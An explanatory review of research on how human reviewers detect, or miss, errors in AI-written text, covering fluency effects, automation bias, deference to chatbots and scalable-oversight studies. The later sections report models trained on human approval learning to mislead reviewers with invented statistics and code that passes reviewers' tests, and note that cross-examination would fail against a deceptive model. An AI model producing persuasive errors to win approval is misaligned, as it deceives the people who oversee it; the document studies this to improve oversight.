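Reber and Unkelbach give two reasons why true statements might be more fluent. A fact has one true version and many possible false ones, so people should come across the true version more often than any particular false one. True statements also fit together, and people find coherent material easier to process. A footnote gives a reviewer's example of how strongly fluency could indicate truth. If only one statement in 1,000 were true, but a third of true statements and one in 1,000 false ones were fluent, then a fluent statement would have a 25% chance of being true. That is 250 times the chance for a statement picked at random, though most fluent statements would still be false.

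The first reason still partly applies to AI text. A reader who has often seen 1869 as the canal's opening date should find it easier to take in than 1879, whoever wrote the sentence. But smooth prose makes both dates easier to read, and if readers can't tell whether that ease comes from a familiar fact or good style, they will notice less of the difference. The second reason is weaker, because a language model's false details usually suit the rest of the paragraph. Polish may have been a better sign of accuracy when people did all the writing, since people often write awkwardly about subjects they don't understand.

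People can learn to treat ease of reading as a sign that a statement is false. In an experiment by Unkelbach, participants practised on statements whose truth they knew, printed in colours that made them easy or hard to read. For some participants, all the easy-to-read statements were false, and they later judged hard-to-read statements more likely to be true. They also judged repeated statements less likely to be true, although they had trained on type colour rather than repetition. Reviewers would benefit from such training only if an AI system's wrong answers read more easily than its right ones. If both read equally easily, ease of reading can't help reviewers tell them apart.

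Readers may also get used to smooth text. *Introducing the Truth Effect Database (TED)* cites a finding that the illusory truth effect reliably occurs only when people see easy and hard statements together. If that applies to style, polish might sway reviewers more when they read polished AI answers alongside rough human drafts than when they read only polished AI answers. The evidence is thin, because only 5 of the 366 estimates that Ye and colleagues combined came from studies in which each person saw just one kind of statement.

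### Whether a model's wrong answers look different

Testing whether the two probabilities differ for AI text requires comparing a system's right and wrong answers. Pandey, Pandey and Raghu (2026) made this comparison in *Confidently Wrong, Silently So*, using the small language model that Apple builds into its devices and makes available to app developers. They collected 3,019 short answers for which the model's self-reported confidence was at least 80 out of 100. Of these, 858 were right and 2,161 were wrong.

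The researchers compared right and wrong answers on 15 visible features, including length, readability, hedging words, specific details and stated confidence. Stated confidence differed most, but someone using it to pick the right answer from a random pair of one right and one wrong would succeed only about 53% of the time. A classifier that used all 15 features scored 0.55, where 0.5 means guessing, and a more flexible one scored 0.57.

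If the classifier's scores followed bell curves, 0.55 would correspond to a d′ of about 0.17. A reviewer who judged by these features alone and wrongly flagged 10% of the right answers would catch about 13% of the wrong ones. Pandey and colleagues call 0.55 equivalent to chance because it falls below 0.60, the level at which they thought a filter would start to be useful. The classifier did slightly better than chance, so the wrong answers did look different, but the difference was too small to help a reviewer.

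Three other small models scored 0.54, 0.59 and 0.64. The paper says Apple's errors were harder to detect than the other models', but those of Google's Gemma, which scored 0.54, were very slightly harder. Even for the model that scored 0.64, the same reviewer would catch only about 22% of the wrong answers.

Apple's model also sounded equally sure of everything. On a larger set of factual questions, its stated confidence averaged 98.8 out of 100 and did not usefully indicate whether it was right. The two probabilities are therefore almost equal here, which makes the cue almost worthless.

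Pandey and colleagues acknowledge that they measured text, not readers. Nobody in the study tried to spot an error, so the audit suggests only that a reader with no reference would have found almost nothing in the text to help them spot one. The answers were also too short to leave much room for style, and the model got most of its confident answers wrong, so the figures may not apply to a leading model writing several paragraphs.

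In a separate test, answer length did not help tell right answers from wrong ones on trivia questions, but it scored 0.68 on mathematical word problems. Pandey and colleagues suggest that length reflects difficulty, since the model writes more when a problem takes more working out. If so, a reader should be more suspicious of a long solution than a short one.

### Length, references and confident wording

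In *What large language models know and what people think they know*, Steyvers and colleagues (2025) found that longer explanations made people more confident in a model's answers even when the answers were no more accurate. According to *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), Steyvers and colleagues also found that expressions of certainty such as "I am sure" increased people's trust.

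A confident tone can help people judge an answer if it is more common in right answers than in wrong ones. Steyvers and colleagues created this pattern by adjusting explanations so that the wording reflected the model's internal confidence, and people became better at telling which answers were right. A reviewer can't tell from an answer whether its developer has made a similar adjustment.

Oliveira and colleagues studied how people evaluate longer answers. In three rounds of ten, seven and six questions, three members of their team rated answers from four chatbots without knowing which chatbot had written which. Two other members analysed the ratings. The evaluators tended to treat length, formal structure and the number of references as signs of quality. One complained that an answer was "too brief", though the analysts considered it clear and complete. Answers with many references often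 scored well for credibility even when the references were outdated, irrelevant or impossible to open.

Answers to a question about bus passengers' rights ranged from 386 to 1,551 words. The analysts thought the extra length didn't make the longest answer, from Google's Gemini, any better, but the evaluators didn't always object to its display of references. Another question asked what had changed in a UNESCO charter on AI in education that doesn't exist. Gemini correctly said there was no such charter, then listed changes anyway. None of the evaluators reported the contradiction, although they were looking for errors in that round.

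The evaluators also disagreed with one another. When an answer about travelling to a meeting didn't give a train timetable, one evaluator gave it the lowest score for relevance, another gave it a middling score, and the third gave it the highest score without comment. Some scores didn't match the evaluator's own explanation, so Oliveira and colleagues suspected that evaluators had based those scores on an overall feeling about the answer.

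This is a small study of three academics from the team that designed it. It didn't compare long and short versions of the same answer, so the evaluators may have liked some of the long answers because those answers contained more of what they wanted to know. Steyvers and colleagues provide better evidence that length itself raises confidence. Oliveira and colleagues add that experienced researchers can also mistake a long list of references for a well-supported answer.

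AI systems can also be very persuasive. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, June 2026) found that AI out-persuaded debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. Changing someone's mind or getting them to donate is different from getting a false date past them, and an argument may persuade people because it's sound. But a reviewer who finds an AI system's case convincing should ask whether it would be about as convincing if it were wrong. If so, their conviction is no evidence that it's right.

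### Making text harder to read

If easy reading makes people less careful, harder reading might make them more careful. *Using metacognitive cues to infer others' thinking* cites Alter, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2007) and Thompson for the idea that how easily a first answer comes to mind affects how much people feel they need to think. In their best-known experiment, Alter and colleagues gave 40 students three puzzles, including the bat-and-ball problem. 90% of those who read the puzzles in a clear font got at least one wrong, compared with 35% of those who read them in a small, faint font.

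The result didn't hold up. *Disfluent fonts don't help people solve math problems* (Meyer, Frederick and colleagues, 2015) combined the original data with 16 attempts to repeat the experiment. It found that hard-to-read fonts had no effect on how many puzzles people solved, either overall or in any of the particular groups or conditions it checked. People took slightly longer with the harder fonts, but apparently spent the extra time reading rather than thinking.

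This is consistent with the finding that people are less likely to believe statements in hard-to-read colours, because Reber and Schwarz's participants were less willing to answer "true" whether a statement was true or false. Faint type may lower the criterion for flagging an answer, but it doesn't change d′. A reviewer who printed AI answers in pale grey might flag more errors, but also more correct answers, and could get the same result in readable type by flagging on weaker suspicion.

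## How seeing the AI's answer weakens a reviewer's doubts

A reviewer of AI output usually sees the system's answer before forming their own, and knows that a machine wrote it. Either can weaken the reviewer's doubts, whatever the style of the text. Psychologists use the term automation bias for people's tendency to accept a machine's output, or stop looking for errors in it, because a machine produced it.

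### Errors of commission and omission

The medical review *Augmentation or erosion?* reports that researchers first described automation bias in aviation and later found it among clinicians who used decision-support software. It can lead to errors of commission, in which people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, in which they fail to look for a problem the system didn't flag. For example, a pilot might shut down a healthy engine because of a false fire warning, or overlook a real fire because no warning light came on.

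A reviewer of the answer about the Suez Canal who remembers 1869 but accepts 1879 because the AI system gave it makes an error of commission. If the publisher also uses software that highlights doubtful statements, a reviewer who doesn't check the date because the software didn't highlight it makes an error of omission. Experiments with chatbots mostly test errors of commission, because researchers can easily give people a wrong answer and count how often they accept it.

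*Augmentation or erosion?* describes one such experiment, by Dratsch and colleagues, in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, but 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%. The ratings don't show whether the radiologists who followed wrong suggestions saw nothing odd or saw something and deferred to the suggestion.

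### When it makes sense to check less

Relying on a machine sometimes makes sense. Suppose a check takes five minutes and catches every error, and an error that gets through takes two hours to fix. If one answer in ten is wrong, skipping the check loses 12 minutes per answer on average, so every answer is worth checking. If one in 100 is wrong, the average loss is only 1.2 minutes, and checking every answer wastes time.

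If one answer in 100 is wrong, an answer that the reviewer from the earlier example doubts has about a 5.7% chance of being wrong. It is still very probably right, so replacing it with a guess would be foolish. But leaving it unchecked would now mean an average loss of 6.9 minutes, which is more than the check would take. It can therefore be sensible to stop checking most of a reliable system's answers and still follow up every doubt.

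This works only if the reviewer keeps having doubts. Someone who expects a system to be right may read less closely, and people who read less closely tend to notice fewer wrong words. The calculation also assumes that errors harm the reviewer. If they harm the publisher's readers instead, the reviewer saves five minutes and the readers are worse off.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use "cognitive surrender" to mean adopting an AI system's answer with little scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish this from using AI like a calculator, to handle part of a problem while still thinking about the whole. They don't consider cognitive surrender irrational in itself, because the system may be better at the task.

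Their three experiments, with 1,372 people in total, used seven puzzles like the one about the bat and the ball, each with a tempting wrong answer. Most participants could choose to consult a chatbot based on OpenAI's GPT-4o as they worked. Hidden instructions made the chatbot give either the correct answer or the tempting wrong one, chosen at random for each puzzle, with a short explanation.

In the first experiment, 238 people had access to the chatbot and 121 didn't. Those with access consulted it on about half of the puzzles. When they consulted it and it was wrong, they followed its advice 79.8% of the time. They followed its advice on about 42% of all the puzzles it would have answered wrongly, including those on which they didn't consult it.

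Even 42% overstates the chatbot's influence, because its wrong answers were the ones people tend to give anyway. Accuracy is a better measure. The table's columns for a right and a wrong chatbot include every puzzle on which people could have consulted it, whether or not they did.

| Share of puzzles solved | Chatbot right | No chatbot | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First experiment | 71.0% | 45.8% | 31.5% |
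| Third experiment, without payment or feedback | 68.5% | 42.4% | 30.7% |
| Third experiment, with payment and feedback | 81.0% | 64.2% | 45.5% |

In the first experiment, access to a chatbot lowered accuracy by about 14 percentage points when the chatbot was wrong and raised it by about 25 when the chatbot was right. People with access therefore solved slightly more puzzles overall than people without, even though the chatbot was wrong half the time. They were also more confident, at 77.0% on average compared with 65.3%. Their confidence didn't fall reliably when the chatbot was wrong on more puzzles.

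People had some sense of which advice was bad, rejecting 20.2% of the wrong advice and 7.3% of the right advice. Treating each rejection as a flag gives a d′ of about 0.6. About half of the advice they saw was wrong, and so was about 46% of the advice they accepted, so their acceptance was a very weak sign that an answer was right. People who trusted AI more were more likely to follow wrong advice, and people who did well on a short intelligence test were less likely to.

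In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. On puzzles without the chatbot, the time limit cut accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. When people consulted the chatbot, they followed wrong advice about as often with the limit (72.3% of the time) as without it (74.6%). But in an analysis of all three experiments, people under time pressure rejected wrong advice and then found the right answer only 6.2% of the time, about 12 points less than usual.

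Payment and feedback helped more. In the third experiment, with 450 people, some participants earned 20 cents and an entry in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned after each puzzle whether they were right. They rejected 42.3% of the wrong advice they saw, compared with 20.0% for the other participants, and accepted slightly more of the right advice. These figures correspond to a rise in d′ from about 0.3 to about 1.2, which means they were better at telling right advice from wrong, not just more suspicious of all advice. They probably worked harder on the puzzles themselves, which gave them something to compare the advice with. Even so, they solved far fewer puzzles when the chatbot was wrong than when they had no chatbot. Since the same people received both payment and feedback, we can't tell from this experiment which of the two mattered.

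Shaw and Nave count every case of following the chatbot's wrong advice as surrender. That would include people who worked out the tempting wrong answer alone and then found that the chatbot agreed, and people who doubted the advice but accepted it anyway. Participants didn't record an answer before consulting the chatbot, so there is no way to tell these people apart from those who never thought about the puzzle. In the third experiment, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right. This suggests that few of them still felt much doubt by the time they answered, though the average confidence includes puzzles on which they didn't consult the chatbot.

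### Fewer people say "I don't know"

A reviewer who is unsure can also decline to judge, but is less likely to do so when an AI system's answer is visible. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, ran five experiments with 3,132 people in total. They asked six questions about small visual details in films, such as the colour of the turtle in the animated film *Momo*. Participants could always decline to answer, and in each experiment some could see an AI system's answers.

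Marcoccia and colleagues deliberately chose a model, Step 3.5 Flash, that got these questions wrong almost every time. If its advice had been good, the researchers couldn't have told whether people followed it out of good sense or because they had stopped using their own judgement. The results therefore measure what people lose by deferring to bad advice, and don't show whether AI helps on balance. Three stronger models often answered the questions correctly, although all three got the hardest question wrong.

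The main results come from different experiments. In the second, people without AI declined to answer 44% of the questions, while people who could consult it declined 3%. Across all the groups that weren't paid for accuracy, the share of correct answers was 27.5% without AI and 9.2% with it. The third experiment measured confidence, which averaged 29.6 out of 100 without AI and 75.9 with it, again among people who weren't paid for accuracy.

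The drop in correct answers means some people gave up answers they knew or could have worked out. If people had used the AI system only for questions they couldn't answer, they would have given more wrong answers but no fewer right ones.

The last three experiments tested whether money would make people more careful. Some participants gained 10 cents for each correct answer, lost 10 cents for each wrong one, and got nothing for declining to answer. Among people with AI, payment raised the share of correct answers from 7–11% to 14–17%, depending on the experiment. When people could choose whether to consult the AI system, those paid for accuracy consulted it less. Marcoccia and colleagues compare this with earlier research in which people made fewer errors of commission when held accountable for their accuracy.

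But paid participants with AI declined at most 8% of the questions, and this cost them money. In the last experiment, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Paid participants who saw it got 14% of the questions right and declined 7%, which works out to an average loss of about 39 cents over six questions. Those without AI got 27% right and declined 39%, for an average loss of about 4 cents.

The confidence ratings suggest that most people weren't hiding a strong doubt, since someone who privately distrusted an answer but wrote it down anyway would probably have given it a low rating. But many participants may never have doubted the AI system's answer in particular, because they had no memory of the film to compare it with. They would have been unsure until the answer made them feel sure. Marcoccia and colleagues leave open whether this happened because people trusted the AI system, because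 having an answer made it easier to commit to one, or because the answer was so fluent that they no longer felt unsure.

People's confidence in their own judgements can also follow the confidence that an AI system expresses, as it did in an experiment by Li and colleagues described in *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026). Those who had used a confident system remained more confident after they no longer had it, and feedback only partly reduced the effect.

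### Giving up a confident, correct answer

To find out whether people override their own judgement, researchers need to record that judgement before showing them any advice. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had students answer 30 hard two-option questions about science, logic and probability, and rate their confidence. The students then discussed five of the questions with an adviser and answered them again. The adviser was usually a chatbot, which the researchers had instructed to argue for a particular answer. In the first experiments, the researchers warned students that the adviser might not always be correct.

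In the third experiment, 420 students each discussed five questions with a chatbot. The last was the one the student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and on this question the chatbot always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had learned after each earlier discussion whether the chatbot was right. Among them, 67% gave up their correct answer if the chatbot had been right every time, compared with 21% if it had been wrong every time. Among students who had received no feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

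The chatbot's error was therefore more dangerous when its record was good, and a bad record protected students only if someone told them about it. Some of this deference was reasonable. The questions were so hard that students in the first two experiments initially got 49% right, no better than guessing. Students who received feedback also learned that they had got about half of the earlier questions wrong, despite being confident then too.

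These students had already chosen the correct answer, so they could see that the chatbot disagreed with it. Those who switched overrode a judgement they were sure of, but they may not have overridden a doubt about the chatbot's answer, because its argument may have removed that doubt. Among students who saw only a message naming the wrong answer as correct, with no reasons, 17% switched, compared with 42% of those who had a conversation with the chatbot. Most of the effect therefore came from the chatbot's arguments.

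Confidence gave students some protection against false arguments. In the first two experiments, each student and the chatbot first discussed a question that the student had answered confidently. When the chatbot disagreed, it persuaded the student 84% of the time if it was arguing for the truth and 57% of the time if it wasn't. On the questions that students were least sure about, true arguments worked no better than false ones. That fits the idea that people need something to compare an answer with in order to sense an error.

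Students in the second experiment may also have had doubts that they didn't act on. Without any feedback, they rated a chatbot that had been wrong four times in a row as less accurate than one that had been right four times. Yet the inaccurate chatbot persuaded 89% of students on the final question, compared with 90% for the accurate one. But students gave their ratings at the end, so they may not have had these doubts while they were talking to the chatbot.

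Two studies of a simpler task raise the same difficulty. In *Humans inherit artificial intelligence biases*, people judged whether images contained more dark or light cells. They made almost no errors except on the images for which an AI system gave biased advice. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, which also used biased advice, 93% of participants who had been warned said afterwards that they had noticed errors in the AI's results, as did 81.6% of those who hadn't. So most people noticed some errors, but they may still have missed the ones they accepted.

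### Grades labelled as AI or human

In Jones and colleagues' fourth experiment, students followed a chatbot's advice 83% of the time and another person's 65% of the time. But the chatbot and the people argued differently, so the gap doesn't show how much the source label matters. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested the label by itself in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*

In one study, 1,339 teachers in Greece graded a piece of student work after being told that a colleague or an AI system had given it 5 out of 10. A checklist showed which of the student's five answers were correct. For some teachers, four answers were correct, so the fair grade was 8 and the score they saw was too harsh. For the others, only one was correct, so the fair grade was 2 and the score was too lenient.

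When the score was too harsh, the teachers' grades were on average 1.39 points from the fair grade under the human label and 1.59 points under the AI label. After adjusting for differences between teachers, Goulas and colleagues estimated that the AI label widened the gap by 0.30 points, or 22%. The 22% measures how much further the grades were from the fair grade, not how many more errors teachers missed. When the score was too lenient, the average gap was between 1.8 and 1.9 points under both labels, with no reliable difference.

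The 22% can make the label's effect look larger than it was. The harsh score was 3 points too low, and teachers corrected only about half of that error with either label. Every teacher saw a score of 5, so the experiment can't show how they would have graded the work without seeing a score.

The checklist was on the page, so teachers didn't miss the error for lack of a reference. On average they moved more than a point from the harsh score towards the fair grade, so many must have noticed that the score was too low. Some apparently saw the error but corrected only part of it, and others may have accepted the 5 without counting the correct answers. The averages don't show how many teachers did each.

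Goulas and colleagues argue that teachers deferred to the harsh AI score because they saw the AI system as competent and responsible. That explanation is hard to reconcile with their finding that teachers rated the AI system as less able than the human grader, whether the score was harsh or lenient. Teachers gave these ratings after grading, so the ratings may partly reflect the grades they had just given. In *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, Dolan (2026) quotes Megalokonomou as saying, "Distrust didn't make them more vigilant". Overseers may therefore learn little about how reviewers will treat AI errors by asking them whether they trust AI.

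The label's effect on harsh scores was clearest among teachers who were younger, had a postgraduate degree or felt confident with technology. The estimates for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers, so the differences between groups are uncertain.

### Physicians with AI training

Training in AI doesn't fully protect people either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, which tested whether wrong advice from a chatbot would mislead physicians who could choose whether to consult it. According to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*, the 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour programme on AI. They worked through six fictitious cases, and about 70% consulted the chatbot, GPT-4o. One group received advice without errors, and the researchers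 inserted serious errors into the other group's advice.

The newsletter AI-Rx reports that the errors affected three of the six cases. Physicians who received the flawed advice scored 73.3% on average, compared with 84.9% for the other group. The newsletter also gives the difference as 14 points, presumably after statistical adjustment, since the averages differ by 11.6. Physicians' top diagnosis was correct 18.3 percentage points less often with the flawed advice.

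AI-Rx describes this as a loss caused by exposure to AI, but both groups could consult the chatbot, so some of the difference may come from good advice helping the first group. The trial shows that physicians do worse with bad advice than with good advice, but not whether they would have done better with no advice. The scores also can't show whether physicians who accepted a wrong suggestion had felt any doubt about it.

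A later trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, gave 72 physicians trained in using AI optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1 that was wrong in three of six cases. The treatment group also saw the chatbot's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, a numerical rating and a coloured traffic light based on three other models.

 

Physicians who saw these cues scored significantly higher than those who saw only the advice. Such a cue can prompt a physician to recheck an answer they hadn't doubted. It could also cause errors of omission, because a green light beside a wrong answer gives them a reason to skip the check.

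People don't always defer to machines. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions didn't improve their performance on average. Older research on advice from other people, summarised by Marcoccia and colleagues, found a similar pattern. People typically move only about a third of the way towards an adviser's view, even when moving further would make them more accurate. The radiologists in the experiment by Dratsch and colleagues deferred much more, perhaps partly because they had just seen ten correct suggestions in a row.

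Agarwal and colleagues also found that radiologists treated the AI prediction and their own information as independent evidence, even though the two overlapped. A reviewer can make the same mistake with text. If they vaguely remember reading that the Suez Canal opened in 1879, and the AI gives the same year, the agreement feels like confirmation, but both may have got the date from the same faulty web page.

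## How often reviewers catch errors in language-model output

In most experiments on automation bias, people solve a problem with advice from an AI system. A reviewer only has to decide whether a finished answer is good enough to use. In a few studies, people reviewed answers that the researchers already knew were right or wrong, so it is possible to calculate how many errors they caught. The results vary a lot, partly because some reviewers had nothing to check the answers against and others had a source but no time to read it.

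### Questioning the system that gave the answer

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on scalable oversight, the study of how people can check AI systems more capable than themselves. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. They guessed alone, then questioned OpenAI's GPT-3.5, now an old model, and answered again. The researchers told them that the model was usually but not always right. When asked directly, it had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly. Participants could consult no other source and spent about seven minutes on each question.

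People got 55% right before questioning the model, barely better than guessing, and 71% right afterwards. The model scored 75%, so they would have done better by accepting all of its answers.

The share of correct verdicts doesn't always show whether people's flags are useful, so it helps to calculate catch and false-alarm rates too. If finally choosing the other option counts as flagging the model's answer, people flagged 72 of the 192 answers that the model got wrong, a catch rate of 37.5%. Their overall score implies that they also flagged about 18% of its right answers. These rates give a d′ of about 0.6, similar to that in Shaw and Nave's first experiment with puzzles and a chatbot.

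About 41% of the answers people rejected were wrong, compared with 25% of all the model's answers, so a rejection was some evidence of an error. But 20% of the answers they accepted were also wrong, and their judgments were less accurate overall than accepting every answer would have been. Because the model gave three right answers for every wrong one, reviewers had to reject wrong answers at more than three times the rate they rejected right ones to do better than that, and they rejected them at only about twice the rate.

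Even 37.5% overstates how often people caught errors. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations and found that in 20 of them the model had argued for the right answer this time, so the person only had to agree. Four people seem to have given the opposite of the answer they meant, and six had learned nothing useful. One already knew the answer, and another broke the rules by asking an outside source. In the remaining 40 conversations, people got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer by asking in different ways, or did both.

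These people knew little about contract law or Lojban, but they could use contradictions in the system's output to spot errors. Recchia and colleagues point out that this method depends on the system being inconsistent, so it would probably fail against a model whose false beliefs were consistent with each other, or one that was good at deceiving people.

Half of the participants first read arguments that the model had written for both options. Their final accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments had no reliable effect on how much people improved. The arguments did make people more accurate on the questions the model got wrong, with no matching loss on the ones it got right. That comparison wasn't planned in advance, so it needs repeating. A bonus for questioning the model well made no reliable difference.

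### Twenty minutes of online research

The second experiment gave people more time and let them use the internet. Recchia and colleagues hired 106 freelancers in the UK to each work through 48 questions on law, surgery and Lojban translation over several weeks. For each question, GPT-4 had written out its reasoning and an answer, and 75% of its answers were right. The freelancers rated how likely each option was to be correct before seeing the model's answer, after reading it, and again after about 20 minutes of online research without AI tools.

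Researching the model's answer made participants more confident in it, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. They got 74% of the questions right, about what they would have scored by accepting every answer unread. Some also received GPT-4's suggestions of what to look up to check its answer. They scored 73%, and experts thought only about 40% of the suggestions were likely to help. Later participants could earn $15 for each correct answer, but research still raised their confidence in wrong answers.

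Recchia and colleagues attribute this to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour information that fits what one already believes. They suggest that people grew more confident in the final answer whenever they found support for any of its claims. One question was which of two Lojban translations of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry" was better. Both translations began with the same words, and GPT-4 suggested checking that these meant "At the funeral, I". Confirming this couldn't help anyone choose between the translations.

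A wrong answer usually contains many true statements, so confirming one is only weak evidence that the rest are true. Suppose lookups confirm 95% of the claims in right answers and 85% of the claims in wrong ones. If an answer has a 75% chance of being right, confirming one randomly chosen claim raises that chance only to 77%, while refuting one lowers it to 50%. For example, a reviewer may confirm an answer's claims about who financed the Suez Canal and how much it shortened the voyage to India, and then feel they have checked the answer without having looked up the opening date.

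Ten other people answered the same questions through online research, without seeing GPT-4's answers. They averaged 73%, no worse than the people who had seen the answers, but their scores varied far more. Two got 90% and 88% right, better than all 106 people in the main experiment, and two got 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, but the pattern suggests that seeing the model's answer first moved the scores of both strong and weak researchers closer to the model's accuracy.

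### An earlier success and a possible explanation

These results are less encouraging than those of Samuel Bowman and colleagues, who reported in 2022 that people talking to a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The questions tested factual knowledge (MMLU) and comprehension of long passages (QuALITY). Bowman and colleagues thought that cross-examining the model and asking it for specific information had helped people spot its weaknesses.

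Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations. On the factual questions, people who answered correctly had sent an average of 4.5 messages, compared with 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly. In a second set of data from the same researchers, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. If people had succeeded because of cross-examination, longer conversations should have produced more right answers.

The reanalysis suggests a simpler strategy, in which people give their own answer when they know it and otherwise accept the model's. Together, the person and the model can outperform either one alone, even if the person never detects an error by examining the model's reasoning. The person's knowledge becomes less useful as models learn the facts that people used to know better.

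This explanation fits the data, but so does another. People probably talk longer about harder questions, which they are also more likely to get wrong, and that alone would produce the pattern. Conversation length made no difference on the reading questions, so the first explanation doesn't account for people's success there. Short conversations also didn't predict success in Recchia and colleagues' own first experiment, where few people had relevant knowledge.

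### Reviewers short of time

Training on human ratings rewards a language model for answers that people approve of, whether or not they are correct. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether reviewers catch fewer of a model's errors after the model has been trained this way. They used two small models that are now long out of date, one for questions about long passages and one for programming problems.

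Thirty-five freelancers, many of them teachers, writers or editors, had three minutes to decide which of two answers about a passage was correct. They could see the passage, the model's choice and its argument for that choice. Ten students of computer science or electronic engineering had ten minutes to decide whether a program worked, and could write tests and run it. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

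| Material | Wrong outputs approved before training | Wrong outputs approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Answers about a passage, first version | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Answers about a passage, second version | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The two versions of the model for passages were trained on different kinds of human ratings. All the figures cover only questions that the model got wrong both before and after training. The models became hardly any better at the tasks, but the share of wrong outputs that reviewers approved rose by at least 18 percentage points in each case. The programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training and wrote slightly more tests for them, so reduced effort doesn't explain the change.

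Before training, the wrong programs usually failed the first test a reviewer wrote. After training, some wrong programs passed all of the reviewer's three to five tests, and the code was harder to read, so reviewers depended more on those tests. The arguments about passages became more consistent, and the made-up evidence in them became more convincing. One argument about open-access journal funding included invented figures, and the reviewer agreed with it because the "statement and statistics indicate that the answer is correct".

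The catch rates before training, 53% to 59% for passages and 70% for programs, overstate how well reviewers spotted errors. Wen and colleagues counted a reviewer who was exactly 50% sure as having rejected the output, so some of the catches came from undecided reviewers. Reviewers also rejected a lot of correct work. They misjudged 31.3% of all programs written before training, slightly more than the 29.6% of incorrect ones they misjudged, which suggests that they rejected about a third or more of the correct ones.

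Later work casts doubt on the rise. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and concluded that major bugs had made the training unrealistic and unusually easy for the models to exploit. When they fixed the problems in one of the experiments, they found no evidence for the original claims. They don't dispute that training on human approval gives models an incentive to mislead people. The bugs affected how the models learned, so the reviewers' verdicts are still useful evidence of how people cope with persuasive errors under a time limit, but poor evidence of how much ordinary training increases such errors.

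### Programmers checking AI-written assertions

An assertion is a line of code that states what should be true when a program runs. For a program that sorts a list, an assertion might state that no number is smaller than the one before it. That assertion is correct but incomplete, because a faulty program that deleted the whole list would also satisfy it. If an AI system writes both the program and its assertions, a programmer who accepts a bad assertion loses one way to find other errors.

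In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman (2026) asked 86 Python programmers to judge whether such assertions were correct. They recognised 49% of the incorrect assertions and 74% of the correct ones, a false-alarm rate of 26%. Their d′ was again about 0.6, although they knew the programming language and the people questioning GPT-3.5 knew little about the law or Lojban. If 100 of 1,000 assertions were incorrect, programmers with these rates would flag 283, of which 17% would be incorrect, and 7% of the assertions they accepted would also be incorrect.

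The programmers were about as confident in their verdicts on incorrect assertions as on correct ones, so an overseer couldn't have used their confidence to find the errors they missed. Poor explanations reduced the odds of a correct verdict by about 42% and made the programmers more confident.

An AI-written review can also influence where people look. In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews* (2024), 29 professional developers who started from such a review tended to focus on the code it pointed to.

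### Experts as the standard of correctness

Catch rates are harder to find for mathematical proofs, because the experts' verdicts usually serve as the standard of correctness. For *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), human judges marked AI-written proofs as correct or incorrect and explained why, using a reference solution where one existed. They marked fewer than 3% as uncertain, but that doesn't show they missed few errors, because if a judge missed an error and felt sure, the proof was recorded as correct. After several hundred proofs, the researchers started giving judges an AI-written summary of each proof, which the judges said made them faster and better at finding errors.

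*Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025) compared human experts with an automatic grader on olympiad-style proofs. Their average grades for 14 models had correlations of 0.96 on the basic problems and 0.93 on the advanced ones, but averages can agree even when the grades for many individual proofs differ. The automatic grader sometimes missed large logical errors and marked down unusual but correct solutions, though it also seemed able to detect fine points that human graders might overlook. Any error that only the automatic grader detected would have counted against it, because the human grade was the standard.

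Medical text raises the same difficulty, with more disagreement about what counts as an error. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (2025), physicians flagged errors in 57 of 100 AI-drafted messages to patients, while two versions of an AI checker flagged errors in 43 and 36. Physicians flagged more problems with clinical reasoning and far fewer with wording than the checkers did. The counts don't show whether physicians caught errors that the checkers missed or raised more false alarms.

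A second physician may not settle whether an answer contains an error. In *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025), physicians judging whether a case contained an error agreed with a kappa of only 0.26, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. A faulty standard also distorts the measured catch rate. The reviewer in the first worked example flags 60 of 100 wrong answers and 10% of the 900 right ones. If the standard also counts 45 of the right answers as errors, the reviewer will appear to catch only 44% of errors.

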